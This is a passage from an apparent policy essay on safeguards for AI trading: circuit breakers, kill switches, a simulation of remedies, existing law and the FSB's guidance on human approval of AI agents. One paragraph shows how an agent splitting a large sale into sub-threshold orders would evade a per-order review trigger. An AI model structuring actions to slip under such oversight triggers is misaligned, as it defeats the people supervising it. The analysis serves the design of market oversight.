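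The earliest controls in the table were also the cheapest. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the episode. But each of these controls depends on someone anticipating the particular fault. The order comparison and the firm-wide limit would have worked whatever the cause, which makes them more valuable for AI models, whose mistakes are harder to foresee. Knight had already had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks quoted prices from leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without considering whether others could also send erroneous orders.

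### Halting the whole market

US exchanges pause all share trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. At 20%, they close for the rest of the day. The two pauses apply only before 3:25 p.m., and each can happen only once a day.

A pause gives traders time to check whether a report is true, find cash for margin calls and decide what they would pay. The economists Bruce Greenwald and Jeremy Stein argued in 1991 that buyers stay away from a crash partly because they cannot tell what price their orders will get, and that a halt can bring them back. The five-second pause in futures trading that ended the 2010 flash crash fits this account. But market-wide halts come late, and false news that lowers prices by 5% would not trigger one.

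Halts can also make a fall worse. Suppose a fund plans to sell later in the day. Selling now would cost it an extra 0.2%, but if it waited and a halt trapped it until tomorrow, it would expect to lose an extra 3%. The fund should sell now if the chance of a halt is above 0.2/3, or about 7%. While the index is well above the level that triggers a halt, the chance is lower than that and the fund waits. As the index nears that level, the chance becomes high enough for many funds to sell at about the same time, and their sales help to bring on the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect, and Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set out the theory in 1994. AI traders that estimate the chance of a halt accurately and quickly would probably strengthen the effect, for the same reason that precise information makes investors in a run act together.

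### China's four-day experiment

China introduced market-wide circuit breakers at the start of 2016. A 5% fall in the CSI 300, an index of large companies, paused trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day, the index had fallen 5% by soon after 1 p.m., and it reached the 7% limit within a few minutes of trading resuming. On 7 January, trading paused at 9:42 a.m., resumed at 9:57 and stopped for the day within a couple of minutes, after about 15 minutes of trading in total. The regulator withdrew the breakers that evening and said they had done more harm than good and had drawn prices towards the thresholds.

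The speed of the second fall on both days is the main evidence for a rush to sell. After the pause, everyone knew that a further fall of two points would stop them from selling until the next day. But investors also had other reasons to sell that week. Manufacturing data were weak, the currency was falling, and a ban on sales by large shareholders was due to expire on 8 January. Chinese shares fell by about 5% again on 11 January, when no breaker was in place.

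The US experience of March 2020 supports the opposite conclusion. The S&P 500 triggered the 7% pause on four days that month. It did not reach the 13% threshold on any of them, although it closed 12% down on 16 March. A review by the US exchanges concluded in 2021 that the halts had worked as intended. However, those days provide little evidence about whether prices rush towards the first threshold, because on three of them the index hit 7% within minutes of the opening, mostly because of news and trading overnight.

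The most plausible lesson from so few cases is that designers should keep the thresholds far apart. They should also set the one that closes the market, which leaves people unable to trade until the next day, well beyond the fall expected on an ordinary bad day. China left two percentage points between a pause and a full closure, while the United States leaves six points between its two pauses and another seven before it closes the market.

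### Switching off AI traders

In the June 2026 speech at the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra, Breeden raised a more targeted kind of halt. Breeden said the Bank of England's simulation work with the BIS and the Bundesbank could explore whether markets need guardrails similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, which would limit or stop trading across the market "if faulty AI models cause market meltdown". Computer Weekly put the idea in its headline, *Bank of England explores trading 'kill switches' to contain AI meltdowns*, but Breeden presented it as a question to study, not a proposed rule.

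The main difficulty is that the faulty traders may also supply liquidity. In the opening example, the order book held bids for 2,000 shares. Suppose AI market makers placed the bids for 1,800 of those shares, other traders bid £99.90 for the remaining 200, and the next bid from anyone else is for 2,000 shares at £99.00. A fund that sells 1,000 shares normally receives about 5 basis points less than the midpoint of £100. If a supervisor switches off the AI traders before the sale, the fund sells 200 shares at £99.90 and 800 at £99.00, an average of £99.18, which is 82 basis points below the midpoint.

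Whether a switch that turns off AI traders helps depends on how much of the selling and how many of the bids it removes. Suppose the price fall is proportional to sales divided by the amount that buyers are bidding for. If AI traders account for 70% of the selling and 40% of the bids, switching them off halves the fall, since 0.3/0.6 is 0.5. If they account for 70% of the selling but 80% of the bids, the fall becomes 1.5 times as large. A supervisor would need a recent estimate of both shares before using the switch.

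The positions also remain after the models stop. A fund whose model is off can still receive a margin call, and it may have no one on duty who knows how the portfolio was hedged. An attacker might also try to trigger the switch with false news. A milder switch could avoid some of these problems by stopping AI systems from taking on new risk while letting them reduce their positions slowly and keep quoting prices in small amounts. The supervisor would still need to know which orders come from AI, and from which model, because switching off every provider when one has failed removes a lot of healthy trading.

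### Kohli's comparison of remedies

Safeguards that act earlier may work better than a halt. Kohli used the simulation of AI wealth advice to compare several of them, with AI agents holding 5% of the market. Kohli tested each safeguard with the same price histories, clients and views as in the version without it, so chance differences between runs matter less than in Kohli's other results.

| Remedy | Change in tail liquidation | Change in clients' risk-adjusted return (basis points a year) |
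|---|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | +0.2% | +3 |
| More personalised views | +6% | +41 |
| Random noise added to views | +12% | −226 |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% | +40 |
| Participation breaker | −35% | 0 |
| Varied risk-rule settings | −52% | −2 |
| Spread trades, participation breaker and varied settings together | −63% | +36 |

Once the agents' combined trading passes 20% of the market's daily volume, the participation breaker caps it at 10%. The breaker was active on about 15% of days when used alone, but on only 0.7% when Kohli combined it with the other two remedies. A stricter version cut tail liquidation by 59% by itself, but it restricted trading on more than half of all days. Together, the three remedies cut tail liquidation by 63%. The cut would have been about 76% if they worked independently, but they prevent some of the same sales.

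Varying the settings stops clients' accounts from all reacting at the same point. Suppose clients hold £10 billion of shares and every account halves its holdings after a 15% loss. This puts £5 billion of shares on the market at once. If the triggers are spread evenly between 12% and 18%, each percentage point of loss in that range triggers about £0.8 billion of sales. An 18% fall still triggers the same total sales, and a 13% fall now triggers some, but buyers have more time to respond.

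The best remedy depends on the selling rule. When every agent followed a volatility target, varying the agents' settings cut tail liquidation by 65%, and spreading trades over time cut it by 19%. When every agent sold after a large loss, spreading trades cut it by 34%, while the 8% cut from varied settings could have been chance. Kohli's simplified theory had suggested the reverse. In the full simulation, volatility targets respond mostly to market volatility that every agent sees, which slower trading cannot change. Sales after a large loss come in big blocks, so spreading them out prevents some of the further losses that would trigger sales in other accounts. Varied settings helped less under this rule because the clients' different portfolios already triggered their sales at different points.

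Adding noise to clients' views failed to reduce the group's selling. The random changes mostly cancel out across thousands of clients, so the common risk rules still produce the same wave of selling. The noise also made each agent trade more, so clients turned over their portfolios about 11 times a year instead of once, and paid for every trade.

Using ten equal providers did not change tail liquidation, because the agents' risk rules respond to prices, and prices are the same whichever model an agent uses. Diversity helps when the fault is inside one model, as in Kohli's test with false news, because agents on the other models keep trading normally. When the false news reached every provider, the combined remedy still cut the resulting fall from 122 to 64 basis points. Kohli also recommends diversity against crowding in individual shares, but the measured effect there was small. Among agents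 that traded boldly on their views, diversity reduced the relevant price distortions by about 5%.

The combined remedy cut tail liquidation by 59% to 70% under 14 alternative assumptions, including proportional price impact. The benefit to clients was less consistent, and Kohli claims only that the remedy had no measurable cost. The larger doubt is whether the result carries over to real markets. In the baseline, agents that follow the same rule use similar settings, so the simulation overstates the benefit of adding variation where firms already differ. No one in the simulation trades ahead of the agents, whereas predatory traders in a real market would exploit a fund that announced five days of sales. A fund facing a margin call also cannot wait five days, so the remedy suits clients without debt better than leveraged hedge funds.

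### Why firms will not do this alone

Suppose ten funds can choose between two models, and the better one earns a fund an extra £5 million a year. Each fund that adopts it makes a joint failure more costly, adding £1 million a year to each of the ten funds' expected losses. Every fund has an incentive to switch, because it gains £5 million and adds only £1 million to its own expected losses. Once all ten have switched, each earns an extra £5 million a year but has £10 million more in expected losses. No fund benefits from switching back alone, because it would give up £5 million to save £1 million. This calculation excludes losses to companies and savers outside the ten funds.

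Kleinberg and Raghavan found the same conflict between individual and collective interests in hiring, but without the crisis losses. The conflict also affects how firms sell. In Kohli's simulation, all the agents slowed down together. If one platform spread its sales over five days while its rivals sold at once, it would get worse prices for its clients, much as the slower banks did when Archegos collapsed. Its advisers could reasonably say they had a duty to sell first.

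Order limits, tested fallbacks and a working kill switch are in a firm's own interest, because its shareholders bear the losses when these are missing, as Knight's did. A supervisor mainly has to check that they exist. Exchanges can run the halts. Only an authority that can monitor and bind all the firms can ensure variety in their selling rules and limit their combined trading. Kohli suggests that supervisors treat the settings of client-protection rules as a matter of market stability. But they should avoid prescribing a single volatility target, which would create the uniformity they want to prevent. Requiring a range of settings is better, though a client whose account sold at 12% may object that another client with the same risk tolerance was allowed to wait until 18%.

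### What the law already requires

Most current rules apply to automated trading whether or not it uses AI. In the United States, the SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, covers brokers with a direct connection to an exchange. They must have controls that block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or look erroneous because of their price, size or repetition. They must review the controls every year, and the chief executive must certify them. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first enforcement action under the rule, according to the SEC (2013). One of the rule's stated aims is the stability of the financial system, but each broker applies it only to the orders that pass through its own systems.

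US bank regulators first issued joint guidance on model risk in 2011. They asked banks to keep a list of their models, have independent staff challenge them, and monitor them in use. They also warned that several models in one bank may share assumptions or data, but they did not ask the bank to find out whether its rivals use the same ones. The FSB's consultation cites a 2026 document from the same regulators as one source of testing methods that also suit AI.

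The EU's rules on algorithmic trading, part of a law known as MiFID II, have applied since 2018. They require firms to test their algorithms, set limits on orders and be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. Exchanges must be able to halt trading. Firms that use algorithms to make markets must commit to quoting prices for part of each day. They are exempt in exceptional circumstances, which is when other traders most need their quotes. Trade reports include a code identifying the algorithm that made the trading decision, but each firm assigns its own codes, so two firms that use the same underlying AI model will report different ones.

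### The limits of human approval

The FSB's practices deal directly with AI but are not binding. Mondaq's *The FSB’s Sound Practices For Responsible AI Adoption* describes the draft as a collection of methods that leading institutions already use, and as likely to influence supervisors. The FSB published the final version, with 12 practices, on 15 October 2026.

Much of the debate was about when a person should approve an agent's actions. The June draft called for human approval of high-risk actions, such as transactions above certain thresholds, according to The Standard's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*. It also acknowledged that people cannot approve everything. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reported that an agent may take hundreds of intermediate steps towards a goal and go wrong at any of them,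 so the draft favoured having people set the agent's boundaries and other AI systems alert them to problems.

The FSB's final text is stricter about agents. CNA reports that firms should now set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask for approval, and that the FSB considers more intensive oversight critical in higher-risk uses. *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), a Greek news report from InfoCom, adds that the intensity should also depend on how autonomous, complex and explainable the system is. The FSB dropped a suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees", and warned instead that agents do not reason like people and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes a further warning that an agent's actions can change when it gains new tools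 or receives new prompts. A firm should therefore review its triggers whenever it changes an agent's tools or prompts.

Breeden told the Sintra audience that relying on a person to approve every action of an agent was unlikely to be realistic. If an agent sends 1,000 orders a day and a person needs 30 seconds to check each one, the checks take more than eight hours. A £1 million trigger for review might reduce that to 20 orders and ten minutes. But an agent that splits a £45 million sale into 50 orders of £900,000 would never set it off, so the trigger has to count the total over a period as well as each order. It would still miss ten firms that each sell £900,000 at the same moment.

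### Does AI need its own market rules?

GFMA (2026), an association of financial firms, asked the FSB to keep its approach proportionate, technology-neutral and based on principles, and not to let its examples become detailed requirements. It also welcomed the FSB's point that failing to adopt AI carries its own risks. A good deal of history supports a technology-neutral approach. The formulas of 1987, the quantitative funds of 2007 and Knight's router all caused damage without modern AI, and the market access rule would apply to an AI agent's orders without amendment. A rule limited to AI would also give firms a reason to argue about what counts as AI.

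The case for new rules is that the present ones focus on individual firms. MPs on the Treasury Committee said that the UK authorities' approach exposed the public to "potential serious harm", according to Computer Weekly. In June, Breeden asked whether technology-neutral frameworks would remain sufficient, since they were not designed for autonomous agents. In November, the Bank of England added that recent incidents had illustrated how hard it is to control individual agents and groups of interacting agents.

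The two sides are partly answering different questions, because a rule can be technology-neutral and still cover the whole market. A limit on how much selling one type of risk rule may cause would apply equally to an AI agent, a volatility-targeting fund and a portfolio insurer. Kohli's results support a rule of that kind. To contain a fault inside a widely used model, however, a supervisor has to know which firms' orders depend on that model, and neither the US market access rule nor the EU's algorithm codes would provide that information.
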